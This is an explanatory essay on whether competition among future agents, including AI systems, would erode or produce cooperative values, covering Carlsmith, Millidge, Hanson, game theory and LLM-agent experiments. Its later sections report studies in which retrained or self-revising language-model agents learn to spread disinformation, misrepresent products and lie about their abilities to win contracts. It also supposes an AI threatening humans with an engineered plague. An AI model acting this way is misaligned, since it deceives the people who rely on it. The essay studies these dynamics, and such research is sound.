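The other danger is a rival whose values give it an advantage that no agreement can remove. Carlsmith's main example is a civilisation with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He imagines settlers who arrive in a galaxy and find that they can wastefully burn it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A civilisation that wanted to fill galaxies with happy people would hate to do this, as would one that wanted to fill them with paperclips, so the two could agree to leave the galaxies intact. Locusts would refuse, because they have no other use for the galaxies.

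A patient civilisation could copy the locusts by burning galaxies for speed, but this would use up some of the resources it was trying to save. It would burn galaxies only while the extra speed brought more territory than the burning destroyed, and it would have no reason to burn the last ones. Its losses would depend on how much speed the burning added. A 1 per cent gain in speed over ten billion light years gives a lead of about a hundred million light years, enough to claim a great many galaxies. If burning a galaxy raised speed by only one part in a trillion, locusts would have almost no advantage. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, because it depends on the engineering limits of very fast travel.

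Carlsmith concedes that he chose the locusts to make his point. It would be surprising if no possible set of values had any advantage over good ones, but agents with the values he picked may never arise. But values can also be partly locust-like. An agent that comes to enjoy power a little for its own sake may gain a little more of it, so selection could gradually move a population in that direction. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith also regrets the word "locust" because it suggests a pest and an enemy, and he would like any settlement to include such agents where possible.

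One weakness of Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the essay that Hanson answered in defence of competition, is that its central idea, the "multipolar trap", covers both races and inherent disadvantages. In such a trap, competition for one thing lets each competitor gain by giving up something else of value. This describes both an arms race and a population in which people who give up art to have more children replace those who do not. Both countries in the arms race would welcome a treaty, but the people with large families may have exactly what they want, in which case a treaty would offer them nothing.

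Carlsmith thinks the essay does not separate these cases clearly enough. Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", a power that would shape the world according to human values. A Gardener could solve both problems, but a treaty would be enough to solve the first. Only the second requires someone to restrain agents who would rather continue, and asking for that is much more dangerous.

### Scruples, dependants and persuasion

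Locusts are an extreme case, but more ordinary differences could also put good values at a disadvantage. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or exploit its workers has fewer strategies available than one that will do anything. If the most productive political system were cruel, people who opposed cruelty could copy it only by being cruel themselves. Carlsmith doubts that the success of liberal societies settles the question, because that evidence covers only a century or two and a small part of the range of possible systems.

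People who care about fragile beings also have more to defend. Christiano points out that an AI that wanted only paperclips could threaten humans with an engineered plague, but humans could not threaten it the same way. Machines may be vulnerable too, since they depend on complicated infrastructure. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage and return once the danger had passed, though most would hate a world in which they had to.

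Threats can also help a minority. If 1 per cent of agents are willing to destroy the world unless they receive half of it, the other 99 per cent cannot copy the threat, because they want the world to survive.

Persuasion could favour some values over others even without force. Christiano suggests that it may be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than to subtle commitments. He also warns that if a powerful AI does whatever a particular person wants, a rival has only to change that person's mind. People could protect themselves by talking to almost nobody, but few would accept that.

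Haste may also be an advantage. A civilisation that pauses to consider whether its probes might suffer, or whether its plans are wise, launches later than one that doesn't. The hasty civilisation may win even if its haste is a mistake by its own standards. Christiano thinks reckless agents are less of a concern when the risk is extinction, because it seems much easier to kill everyone deliberately than by accident.

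Agents with bad values can have these disadvantages too. A cruel agent may have rules it will not break, and a selfish one may have children to protect. Competitive strength also depends on the environment, as a shark beats a gorilla in water but not on land. But if many kinds of agent compete for long enough, some will probably lack whichever scruple or attachment is the biggest disadvantage at the time.

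### Whether defence would be enough

Slower civilisations would have less to fear if they could hold what they had already claimed. One commenter on Carlsmith's argument put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent. He reasoned that everything is far away and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first could guard a star system with a small fraction of its resources, while an attacker would have to send far more. He inferred that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

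That inference treats the future as lost if attackers have the advantage and as safe if defenders do. The claim about defenders is doubtful, because a good defence protects only territory that someone already holds. It also makes claiming territory first more valuable, since nobody can take it away later. If burning resources let locusts spread much faster, they could claim most of the reachable universe without attacking anyone. The commenter's figure is therefore reasonable only if burning resources makes little difference to the speed of settlement.

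The 80 per cent is a personal judgement, and the commenter named several things that could undermine it. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack. Someone might also learn to set off destructive chain reactions, such as the explosion of stars. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything in its path. An agent with few resources could then do unlimited damage, and no local defence would help.

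### When values and competitiveness part

People have become richer, healthier and in many places freer during centuries of intense competition. This might suggest that competition and human values are compatible, but a simple model shows how they could be compatible for a long time and then cease to be.

A graph can show how fully the world satisfies humanity's deepest values on one axis and competitiveness, meaning success at things like war, politics and profit, on the other. A given technology allows only some combinations of the two. The outer edge of these combinations is the Pareto frontier, where neither quantity can increase unless the other falls. A smith who has a fixed supply of iron and wastes none of it is at such a point, since every extra sword means fewer shields.

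Far inside the frontier, many changes improve both quantities. Better medicine, for instance, relieves suffering and gives a country more workers and soldiers. Such changes become harder to find as the world approaches the frontier. New technology moves the frontier outwards, so both quantities can keep rising as long as invention is fast enough. Once technology is exhausted, or advances only very slowly, further gains in competitiveness require sacrificing values.

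The graph does not show which way the world would then move. The prediction that it would move towards competitiveness depends on the assumption that selection is stronger than any deliberate effort to resist it. The conflict might also be mild. Firms that compete to please their customers gain by giving people what they want, and if most competition were like that, both quantities might be close to their maximum at some point on the graph.

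Carlsmith warns against relying on markets, because they respond to the wishes of whoever has money. If machines came to own most of the wealth, an efficient market would mostly serve machines. In the ForeCast interview he also compares humanity to a middle-sized fish that was created by a smaller one, in a world where bigger fish eat smaller fish. It has good reason to be glad of the process that made it, and equally good reason not to create a bigger fish. The comparison weakens Hanson's appeal to half a billion years of worthwhile lives under competition, because a process can produce creatures that value their lives and later replace them with something they would not value.

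### What a world of locusts would contain

If agents with locust-like values won, how much was lost would depend on what those agents were like. Carlsmith argues that they would be intelligent, unlike real locusts, which do not plan for the next harvest, or a cancer, which dies with its host. An agent that intended to consume galaxies would have to build excellent spaceships, solve unfamiliar problems and outwit intelligent rivals. Its world would contain vast knowledge and intricate technology, though these might do little to make up for the loss.

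Carlsmith thinks the inhabitants of such a world could be conscious, but he is less hopeful that they would feel pleasure. Agents might feel pleasure when they get what they want, but an efficient mind could perhaps pursue its aims without enjoying the result. A world of conscious minds without pleasure might contain a great deal of suffering.

Carlsmith argues that fitness for a purpose does not guarantee beauty, since missiles and factories are fit for their purposes but not especially beautiful. He is replying to some people who expect beauty to survive because it comes from such fitness, as in a gazelle. Cooperation would probably survive in some form because it is useful, but its usefulness gives nobody a reason to be kind to those too weak to return the favour.

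Variety is more likely to survive competition. People who dislike the prospect of a universe full of paperclips often dislike its sameness, which competition need not produce. If each strategy is vulnerable to some other, none wins permanently, and the population may keep changing as an ecosystem does. Such a world would probably also have wars. Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about it much as they feel about wild nature, which some admire and others see as mostly pointless suffering. He thinks a very bad outcome is plausible enough that nobody should let competition run without limits.

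Carlsmith doubts that great intelligence would be enough to protect good values from competition, even if there are moral truths that sufficiently intelligent minds would discover. Competitors need correct mathematics because it helps them build things, but if a false belief in one branch made its holders more powerful, strong enough selection would favour minds that held it. Selection could likewise favour minds that never thought about what was good, or that knew what was good but had lost any desire to act on it.

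## When competition produces cooperative values

Humans evolved from ancestors who competed for food, mates and territory for hundreds of millions of years, often close to starvation. Yet people love their friends, keep promises and feel ashamed when they cheat. If competition produced these motives, further competition won't necessarily destroy them.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge developed this argument in a keynote talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He asked what would happen if no single AI system took control and trillions competed instead. Alexander feared that such competitors would all become identical, each maximising its own growth. Millidge doubts this, because competition in nature has produced a great deal of variety and cooperation.

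### Why one type need not take over

The ocean contains a great many kinds of plankton, even though conditions there ought to favour a single species. The water is much the same over huge distances, and plankton multiply until they run out of light or nutrients. Millidge gives several reasons why no species displaces all the others. An organism has limited energy, so using more for fast growth leaves less for defence. Extra investment in any one ability brings diminishing returns. And a species that becomes common creates opportunities for others, for instance by serving as their food.

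Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common it is. If one kind of plankton spreads, the viruses and grazers that attack it multiply too, and its advantage shrinks. A rare kind that they cannot attack then does better. Millidge compares this to politics, where rivals band together against whoever is winning.

The calculation in which fitness maximisers went from 1 per cent of all resources to 99 per cent assumed that they always grew faster than everyone else. If their advantage instead shrank as they became more common and disappeared once they held 60 per cent, their share would stop there and the eudaemonic agents would keep the other 40 per cent.

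But frequency dependence protects rare types whether or not they are valuable. Millidge grants that plankton presumably have no values, and a future could contain thousands of competing types, none of which anyone today would care about. He therefore also has to explain why selection would favour something like kindness.

### Values as rules of cooperation

His reason is that cooperation is a powerful way to compete. People who share food and fight together will usually beat people who fight alone. But each member can gain by taking more than they give, so the group will fall apart unless it can prevent cheating. Millidge thinks that many human values exist because they solve this problem. Affection leads people to help partners who will later help them, and anger makes them punish cheats. He thinks even envy is useful, because it discourages differences in power so large that one person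 could ignore everyone else. He explains play and curiosity differently, as drives that make animals explore and so learn.

Many mammals seem to have versions of these drives, which suggests that the drives do not depend on anything unique to humans. More abstract values, such as justice, duty and charity, come from culture. People are born with a few drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, and learn far more from what others say and do. Each generation puts its successful habits of cooperation into words and teaches them to the next, and philosophers eventually turn them into theories such as utilitarianism. Liberalism, for example, let people who disagreed about important matters work and trade together. Millidge notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and he thinks societies of AI systems might invent similar arrangements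 for similar reasons.

Millidge also disagrees with Alexander about slack, meaning spare resources that free a population from pressure. Alexander thinks slack protects human values. Millidge replies that populations under little pressure drift, and that most possible outcomes of this drift are strange rather than good.

Hanson answered Alexander by pointing to the worthwhile lives of the past. He also credits competition with whatever has gone right in four billion years of life on Earth. He does not deny that living things cooperate. Cooperation and competition are often nested, as when workers cooperate inside a firm that competes with other firms, and he disagrees with Alexander only about the outermost level.

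But the historical record is weak evidence that any particular value will last. By Hanson's own account, living things have usually got what they want because their wants changed as the world did. A lineage could therefore replace its values many times even if its members were always glad to be alive. The record is also biased, because only creatures that still care about something can ask whether competition has left anything worth caring about.

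### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theory gives a more exact account of when selfish agents will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will do. A common version gives a player these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

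A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two selfish players who meet once will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

Now suppose that after every meeting there is a probability *δ* that they will meet again. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates with such a partner expects 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects gets 5 at once and 1 at every later meeting, which adds up to 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation pays at least as well when

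3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so that *δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At this threshold the players meet twice on average. The top of the fraction is what a player gains by cheating once, and the bottom is the difference between the payoffs from successful cheating and from the mutual defection that follows.

The threshold changes if one player is much stronger. Suppose the stronger player still gets 2.9 when both defect, perhaps because it can take most of what it wants by force. Its threshold is then (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.9), or about 0.95, so it needs to expect about 21 meetings before cooperation is in its interest. If it gets 3 or more from mutual defection, it has no selfish reason to cooperate, even if the meetings never end and the weaker player is willing to cooperate.

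It also matters that neither player knows which meeting will be the last. If both knew, they would defect in it, since nobody could punish them afterwards. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the meeting before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier meeting, back to the first.

Permanent retaliation is severe, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. Under tit-for-tat, which is milder, a player opens by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. With the payoffs above, this sustains cooperation only if *δ* is at least two-thirds, because a cheat can alternate between defecting and making amends. Two tit-for-tat players can still get stuck punishing each other in turn after a mistake, so a forgiving version occasionally overlooks a defection. No strategy is best against every opponent, so Millidge overstates the case when he calls forgiving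 tit-for-tat optimal. Against someone who cooperates unconditionally, for example, constant defection earns more. In the transcript of his talk, he also says the strategy starts by not cooperating. This must be a slip, because two players who began that way and copied each other would never cooperate unless one of them forgave.

The same payoffs show how selection would act on a mixed population. Let *δ* be 0.9, so that each pair meets ten times on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, while two constant defectors earn 10 each. When one of each kind meets, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player 9. If pairs form at random and *x* is the share of tit-for-tat players, they do better on average when

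30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) > 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*),

which requires *x* to be more than 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Above that share, selection spreads cooperation through the population. Below it, the cooperators die out. Competition can therefore produce either result from the same rules, depending on where the population starts.

### Conditions that may not last

Millidge says the evolution of cooperative values depends on several conditions, the first of which is rough equality of power. He points out that a coalition of rivals can restrain an agent that is stronger than any one of them, but nothing restrains an agent that is stronger than all of them combined.

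Agents must also be able to gain from dealing with one another. Humans usually can, because each person wants many different things at different times. An AI that wanted only paperclips and another that wanted only staplers would have much less to trade. Agents also need to know how others have behaved, from memory or reputation, and to communicate well enough to make agreements.

Two of Millidge's conditions are limitations on the agents. Cheating must be possible, because many human values exist to prevent it. If AI systems could read each other's thoughts, deception might disappear, and values such as loyalty with it. Agents must also be unable to calculate the best action in every case. In his account, a rule such as "do not steal" is a shortcut that saves people from working out whether a particular theft would benefit them. A mind with enough computing power would not need the shortcut.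 It might still never steal, but only because it calculated each time that stealing would not benefit it.

Better memory, communication and monitoring make cooperation easier, but they may also make the motives behind human cooperation, such as kindness, unnecessary. AI systems could be much better than humans at all three, so the future could be far more cooperative than the present and still contain very little kindness.

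### Cooperation without humans, trust or friendship

Several commenters on the talk raised this problem. One agreed that a society of machines might well have trust, reputation, coalitions and play, but saw no good reason to expect it to include humans or any machines with experiences. The commenter used the same comparison as Bostrom, who likened his mindless outsourcers to corporations, and thought that a world containing only corporations would be dead, however well they kept their agreements.

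Another commenter observed that human goodness evolved among beings of similar power, and that how humans treat other animals is not encouraging. The threshold of 0.95 explains why. A stronger party has little to lose if relations break down, and farm animals cannot even threaten to break them off. Some people are still kind to animals, so motives that evolved for dealings between equals can extend further, though unreliably.

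Copying further weakens the case that competition produces cooperative values. A human with a large goal needs partners and has to find out whom to trust. An AI that gets more computer chips can run more copies of itself, which already share its goals. One commenter calls this "zombie dynamics", because the copies seek resources to make still more copies. Minds that could merge would need trust even less. But copies might come to disagree as they learnt different things, and they would then have to find out which other copies to trust.

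The same commenter distinguished caring about friendship for its own sake from acting like a friend because it is useful. Useful behaviour can become a habit, but people drop habits easily. Someone who has used one kind of calendar for five years will switch to a better one after a moment's thought. If friendship were that kind of habit, an agent would betray its friends soon after betrayal became advantageous. Millidge's account of values as shortcuts seems to treat them as habits of this kind, whereas most people think real friendship means caring about the friend.

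If minds could inspect each other, they would recognise a partner who would betray them as soon as it became advantageous, and they might prefer one who sincerely cared. Such partners would then have an advantage. But an agent might reassure others just as well with a binding commitment, and nobody knows whether that or sincere care would take fewer resources to build.

Commenters also questioned how similar the values would be to ours. Evolution might have given social, tool-using animals instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Very different instincts might all support cooperation, just as both legs are good for walking. Someone replying in the discussion conceded much of this, agreeing that competition does not systematically produce goodness. They claimed only that it can, and that it did in human evolution. This claim is well supported, and it is enough to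 refute the view that competition must end in worthless lives.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test parts of this dispute on populations of AI agents that run on large language models. An early experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), tested whether agents that never met the same partner twice would learn to cooperate through reputation. Twelve agents played twelve rounds of a donor game. In each round the agents formed pairs, and one member could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. Donors could see what their partner had recently given to someone else. The richer half survived to the next generation, and six newcomers wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'.

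Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times for each of three models, with ten generations per run. Average wealth rose across generations only among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two of those five runs failed. In the failed runs, the first generation gave away 44 and 47 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the others. This looks like the threshold between cooperation and collapse in the calculation above, but five runs are too few to establish one. Agents built on GPT-4o became slightly poorer in all five of their runs.

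In a variant, donors could spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of their partner's. Claude's agents did better with this option, though they hardly ever used it. Agents built on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in about 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer, so punishment did not support cooperation by itself. The role of selection is also uncertain, because Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read. Cooperation may have grown partly because the model tends to write generous strategies.

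*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The strategies were turned into programs that played each other in matches of a thousand rounds. The study then simulated populations of twelve agents, in which higher scorers were more likely to multiply, until every agent had the same attitude. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, the cooperative one won most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral one narrowly won most often for the other two.

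Mistakes made cooperation much harder. When aggressive agents began with eight of the twelve places and each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, aggression took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. With no advantage or disadvantage, it would take over in 67 per cent, its starting share, and it exceeded that in only three of the twelve combinations. The mistakes therefore mostly removed cooperation's advantage without giving aggression one.

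More careful thought also helped the aggressors. When Zúñiga Bolívar asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and rewrite its strategies, the average payoff of the aggressive ones rose from 61 to 91 per cent of that of the cooperative ones. In runs without mistakes, an aggressive majority took over 59 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The increase was smaller for the other three models. This fits Millidge's suggestion that cooperation by simple rules depends on limited computation, though the rewritten strategies were still short programs.

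Institutions can make up for some of these weaknesses. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which individual and collective interests conflict. In a single round with no special arrangements, all the models defected throughout. The study then added one arrangement at a time: repeated play, visible reputations, a mediator that could play for anyone who delegated to it, or contracts that attached payments to particular actions. Contracts and mediators worked best, while repeated play worked much less well when partners varied. Once these arrangements made cooperation profitable, simulated selection for high payoffs increased it.

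The models in *CoopEval* mostly justified their decisions by their own interests and by what their opponents would rationally do. The commenter on friendship would expect this, and it is hardly surprising given that the benchmark tests selfish play. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its choice. Still, a population could cooperate almost perfectly for such reasons without any member caring about another.

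In the simulations in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), users of AI agents copied whichever set-ups had earned the most, and large groups ended up mostly selfish and poor in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly preserved cooperation in two of the games. Group size matters because a contributor to a common fund shares the benefit with everyone. In Tewolde and colleagues' three-player game, a contribution of 1 grows to 1.5, and each player receives 0.5. In a larger group, the contributor's share is usually smaller, and anyone who stops contributing to punish a free rider also harms all the others.

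### When selection changes something else

In cooperation games, agents' payoffs depend directly on whether they cooperate. Selection can also change traits that nobody rewards or punishes. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues demonstrated this with arithmetic problems in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). They ran populations of twenty agents for 25 rounds, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions. Agents earned money for submitting answers. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, each with a reworded version of a successful agent's instructions.

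One market fined agents for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. The other charged them for every token (a fragment of text) they wrote but did not penalise mistakes. Text use fell by about half, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The agents were not told the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have planned these changes. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread because agents that wrote less stayed solvent. Accuracy fell because the model calculates badly when it cannot write out its working.

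Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version, which replaced two agents at random in each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, although with ten runs this could have been chance. Rewording the instructions therefore does not explain the collapse. The collapse occurred in an unusual market, where customers paid in full for wrong answers. Many real customers would notice wrong answers, but some cannot check what they buy.

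In such a case, biologists call accuracy and text use correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other. This complicates both sides of the argument about values. Competition could remove compassion because it was linked to a disadvantageous trait, even if compassion itself was not a disadvantage. It could also preserve compassion that was not useful, if it came with an ability that competitors needed.

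Competition for approval can have similar side effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers retrained the models on the winners. In eighteen of twenty comparisons, the retrained models produced harmful content more often than the originals, despite instructions to be truthful.

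The sizes of these changes vary. After one kind of training, Qwen's social media posts beat the original model's about 57.5 per cent of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Llama's posts also won more often after the same training, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. In sales, Llama's win rate rose to about 56 per cent, while misrepresentation rose only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. Human readers also preferred the retrained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 cases. El and Zou show that competition for approval can increase deception as a by-product, but does not always do so. They compared the retrained models with the originals, so some of the increase may come from retraining itself rather than from the audience's choices.

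Agents that revise their own tactics can arrive at deception more directly. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes a contest in which two agents bid for a client's work and only the agents know their own abilities. According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary, agents that rewrote their own instructions learnt to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. The contest lacked one of Millidge's conditions, because clients who cannot check a bidder's abilities cannot penalise lies.

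### Small advantages and long contests

Experiments this short can detect only large advantages. A type that multiplied 1 per cent faster in each round would gain only about 28 per cent on its rivals in 25 rounds, and in a population of twenty, chance would hide an effect that small. By a common rule of thumb, selection outweighs chance only when an advantage is larger than one divided by the population size, which here is 5 per cent. Yet over a thousand generations or more, the same 1 per cent advantage lets even a very rare type overtake its rivals. An advantage or disadvantage of kindness too small to appear in these experiments could therefore decide the outcome in the long run.

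The experiments also allowed little to vary. Selection in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets could change an agent's instructions but not the model that followed them, and Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations selected from a fixed set of strategies. In both, the dispositions that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had trained into their models stayed the same. Running either experiment for a thousand rounds would mostly show which instructions or strategies suited those models best. El and Zou did change the models, but only through one short training run, and their simulated customers never learnt from a bad purchase.

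The researchers also set the payoffs and kept them fixed, whereas real competitors can change the conditions they compete under. A group that prospers through cooperation may grow strong enough to do without its partners, and it would then have less reason to keep cooperating.

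## How cultures change their values without choosing to

*History as evolution* (2022) uses the field's usual definition of culture, which covers the knowledge, technology, values, beliefs and norms that people can pass to each other and to later generations. People take most of their norms from others, so a society's values can move in a direction that none of its members chose. Similarly, in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, instructions spread because the agents that held them prospered, and accuracy changed without any agent deciding to change it.

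### How norms spread

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson set out the main theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich popularised it in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). The theory starts from the premise that people can find out very little alone. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich point out in *Cultural Evolution* (2015) that humans are weak, slow and unable to tell edible plants from poisonous ones. Foragers still settled most habitats on land, by copying what earlier people had learnt.

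Many people copy whoever has prestige. A learner can see that someone is a good hunter, but not which habits explain the hunter's success, so it makes sense to copy a lot of them. Norms that didn't contribute to that success can then spread along with those that did.

A norm can also be useful without anyone understanding why. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a people in Canada who used divination with bones to decide where to hunt caribou. The ritual randomized where they hunted, so the caribou could not learn which places to avoid. The explanation is plausible, but people can easily think of a use for almost any custom after the fact.

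Conformity, or copying the majority, instead favours whichever norm is already more common. Suppose that in each generation everyone looks at three people at random and adopts whichever of two norms most of them hold. If *p* is one norm's share of the population, its share in the next generation is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A norm that starts at 60 per cent rises to 65 per cent, then 72, and passes 99 per cent in the sixth generation. A norm that starts at 40 per cent falls below 1 per cent just as quickly, even if it would have served everyone better.

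Conformity keeps neighbouring groups different because newcomers adopt the local norms. These differences allow selection to act on whole groups. In the nineteenth century the Nuer of southern Sudan took much of the Dinka's land, partly because Nuer customs of kinship and marriage let them assemble larger fighting forces. Many Dinka survived and became Nuer. This kind of selection is usually slow. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records from New Guinea, where between about 2 and 31 per cent of groups broke up in each generation, and estimated that a useful norm would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread by this route. Norms can spread much faster when groups imitate successful neighbours.

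### Selection and transmission

Lewens (2024) observes in *Cultural Selection* that culture, like living things, shows a pattern of descent with modification. The pattern does not show how much of a change comes from selection, because norms also change as people learn them. The Price equation, which Hendrycks applied to AI systems, separates these two sources of change. The part due to selection is Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄, and the part due to transmission is E(*w* Δ*z*) / w̄.

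Suppose half of a population holds some norm. Let *z* be 1 for those who hold it and 0 for everyone else, so that the average of *z* is the norm's share. Holders have 1.2 children each and the others have 1.0, which makes the average, w̄, 1.1. A tenth of the holders' children drop the norm, and nobody else's children take it up. Then:

- Selection: (0.5 × 1.2 − 1.1 × 0.5) / 1.1 = 0.05 / 1.1, or about +4.5 percentage points.
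- Transmission: (0.5 × 1.2 × −0.1) / 1.1 = −0.06 / 1.1, or about −5.5 percentage points.

Among 100 adults, the 50 who hold the norm have 60 children, of whom 54 keep it. The other 50 adults have 50 children, none of whom hold it. The norm's share therefore falls from 50 per cent to about 49.1 per cent (54 of 110 children), although selection favours it.

The decline would level off at 40 per cent, the share at which *p* equals 1.08*p* / (1 + 0.2*p*), its value in the next generation at these rates. As the norm becomes rarer, its holders' birth rate exceeds the average by more, until the gain from extra children balances the loss from those who leave. If more than a sixth of the holders' children left, the norm would die out. If a tenth of the other families' children adopted it, its share would rise to about 54 per cent in one generation. Birth rates alone therefore cannot show which norms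 will prevail.

### The rise of farming

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of agriculture. Farming yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over land. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Stone Age people had no way to decide together whether farming should spread.

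Assadi thinks most early farmers would have decided against farming if given the choice, because they suffered more malnutrition and disease. Jared Diamond's 1987 essay, which called farming the worst mistake in human history, made the skeletons at Dickson Mounds in Illinois famous. After people there turned to intensive maize growing, defects in tooth enamel became nearly 50 per cent more common, signs of anaemia increased fourfold, and estimated life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19. Assadi objects only to Diamond's word "mistake", because a mistake requires a choice.

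These skeletons are harder to interpret than they seem. James Wood and colleagues (1992), in *The Osteological Paradox*, pointed out that a disease needs time to mark bone, so someone who dies of an infection within days leaves an unmarked skeleton. A cemetery full of damaged bones may therefore hold the people who were best at surviving illness. Birth rates also distort estimates of lifespan. A growing population has more children and buries more of them, even if each child's chance of survival has not changed. Farmers had more children than foragers did, which may explain part of the fall from 26 to 19.

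Evidence from height avoids some of these problems. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with what their DNA predicted. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were nearly four centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, which suggests worse food or more illness in childhood. Farming spread despite poorer health because fitness depends on how many descendants people leave, and settled women could have children at shorter intervals.

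Farming also spread without force. Ancient DNA shows that farmers from Anatolia largely replaced the hunter-gatherers of Europe, but in central Anatolia the first farmers descended mostly from local foragers. Those foragers may have made many small decisions to plant a little more, each sensible at the time. In the interview, Assadi concedes that nobody left memoirs explaining why they became farmers. He also says the possibility of choice matters more to him than whether people would have liked the result. That makes his example easier to defend, since nobody could have chosen the outcome even if it was an improvement. But his definition requires an outcome that almost no one would have chosen, and the evidence for that is weaker.

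People who grow up under a system often come to prefer it, so descendants' approval would not show whether competition had determined their future. Assadi instead asks what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began. He describes two ways competition could determine the future by this test. If technology stopped improving, whatever practices were advantageous at that point could last indefinitely. Competition might also change what people want, so that even if they later took control, they would choose according to the changed values.

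Assadi acknowledges that modern societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He doubts that they will always be able to do so. Rapid invention keeps changing which institutions are advantageous, so no set of institutions has time to displace the rest. If invention slowed, selection would have enough time for that to happen. He thinks that even then, a world government, strong coordination among many powers or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent it.

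### Energy and values

The historian Ian Morris argues that farming changed values as well as health. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he claims that the way a society obtains energy limits how it can organise itself, and that people come to hold the values that suit that organisation. Danaher summarises the theory in *Axiological Futurism*. Foragers have an uncertain food supply and few possessions, so they share, and they accept a fair amount of violence in settling disputes. Farmers depend on heavy manual labour and inherited land. They come to regard inequality and slavery as natural, restrict women's sexuality so that property stays in the family, and condemn private violence. Societies that burn fossil fuels need mobile, specialised workers. They favour political and sexual equality and tolerate very little violence.

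Morris's book includes replies from four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that the values Morris attributes to a whole age are largely those of its rulers, whose subjects may have disagreed. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, wanted more detail about how people in these societies lived. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values people hold from those they ought to hold. A farmer who believes that wives should obey their husbands thinks this is true, and would have less reason to believe it after learning that it merely suited an economy based on ploughing. The novelist Margaret Atwood asked what would happen to modern values if the energy system collapsed.

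Seaford's objection matters most to the causal claim, because a ruling class can impose values that society as a whole did not need. The categories are also broad. Norway and Saudi Arabia both use a lot of energy per person but differ greatly over religion and the position of women. Danaher suggests that abolition probably came after the start of the industrial revolution partly because machines replaced some slave labour. But the new cotton mills increased the demand for slave-grown cotton, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. Energy may make some values easier to maintain without determining which of them a society adopts.

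### Hanson's cultural drift

Morris regards equality and peacefulness as well suited to industrial society. Hanson thinks many modern norms are becoming maladaptive, meaning that groups holding them will shrink relative to others. In the latest version of his argument, *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, Hanson (2026) argues that cultural evolution needs variety, strong selection and an environment that does not change too fast. A few centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of which faced frequent war, famine and disease, and the world economy took about a thousand years to double. Now there are a few world cultures, which almost never die, and the economy doubles every twenty years.

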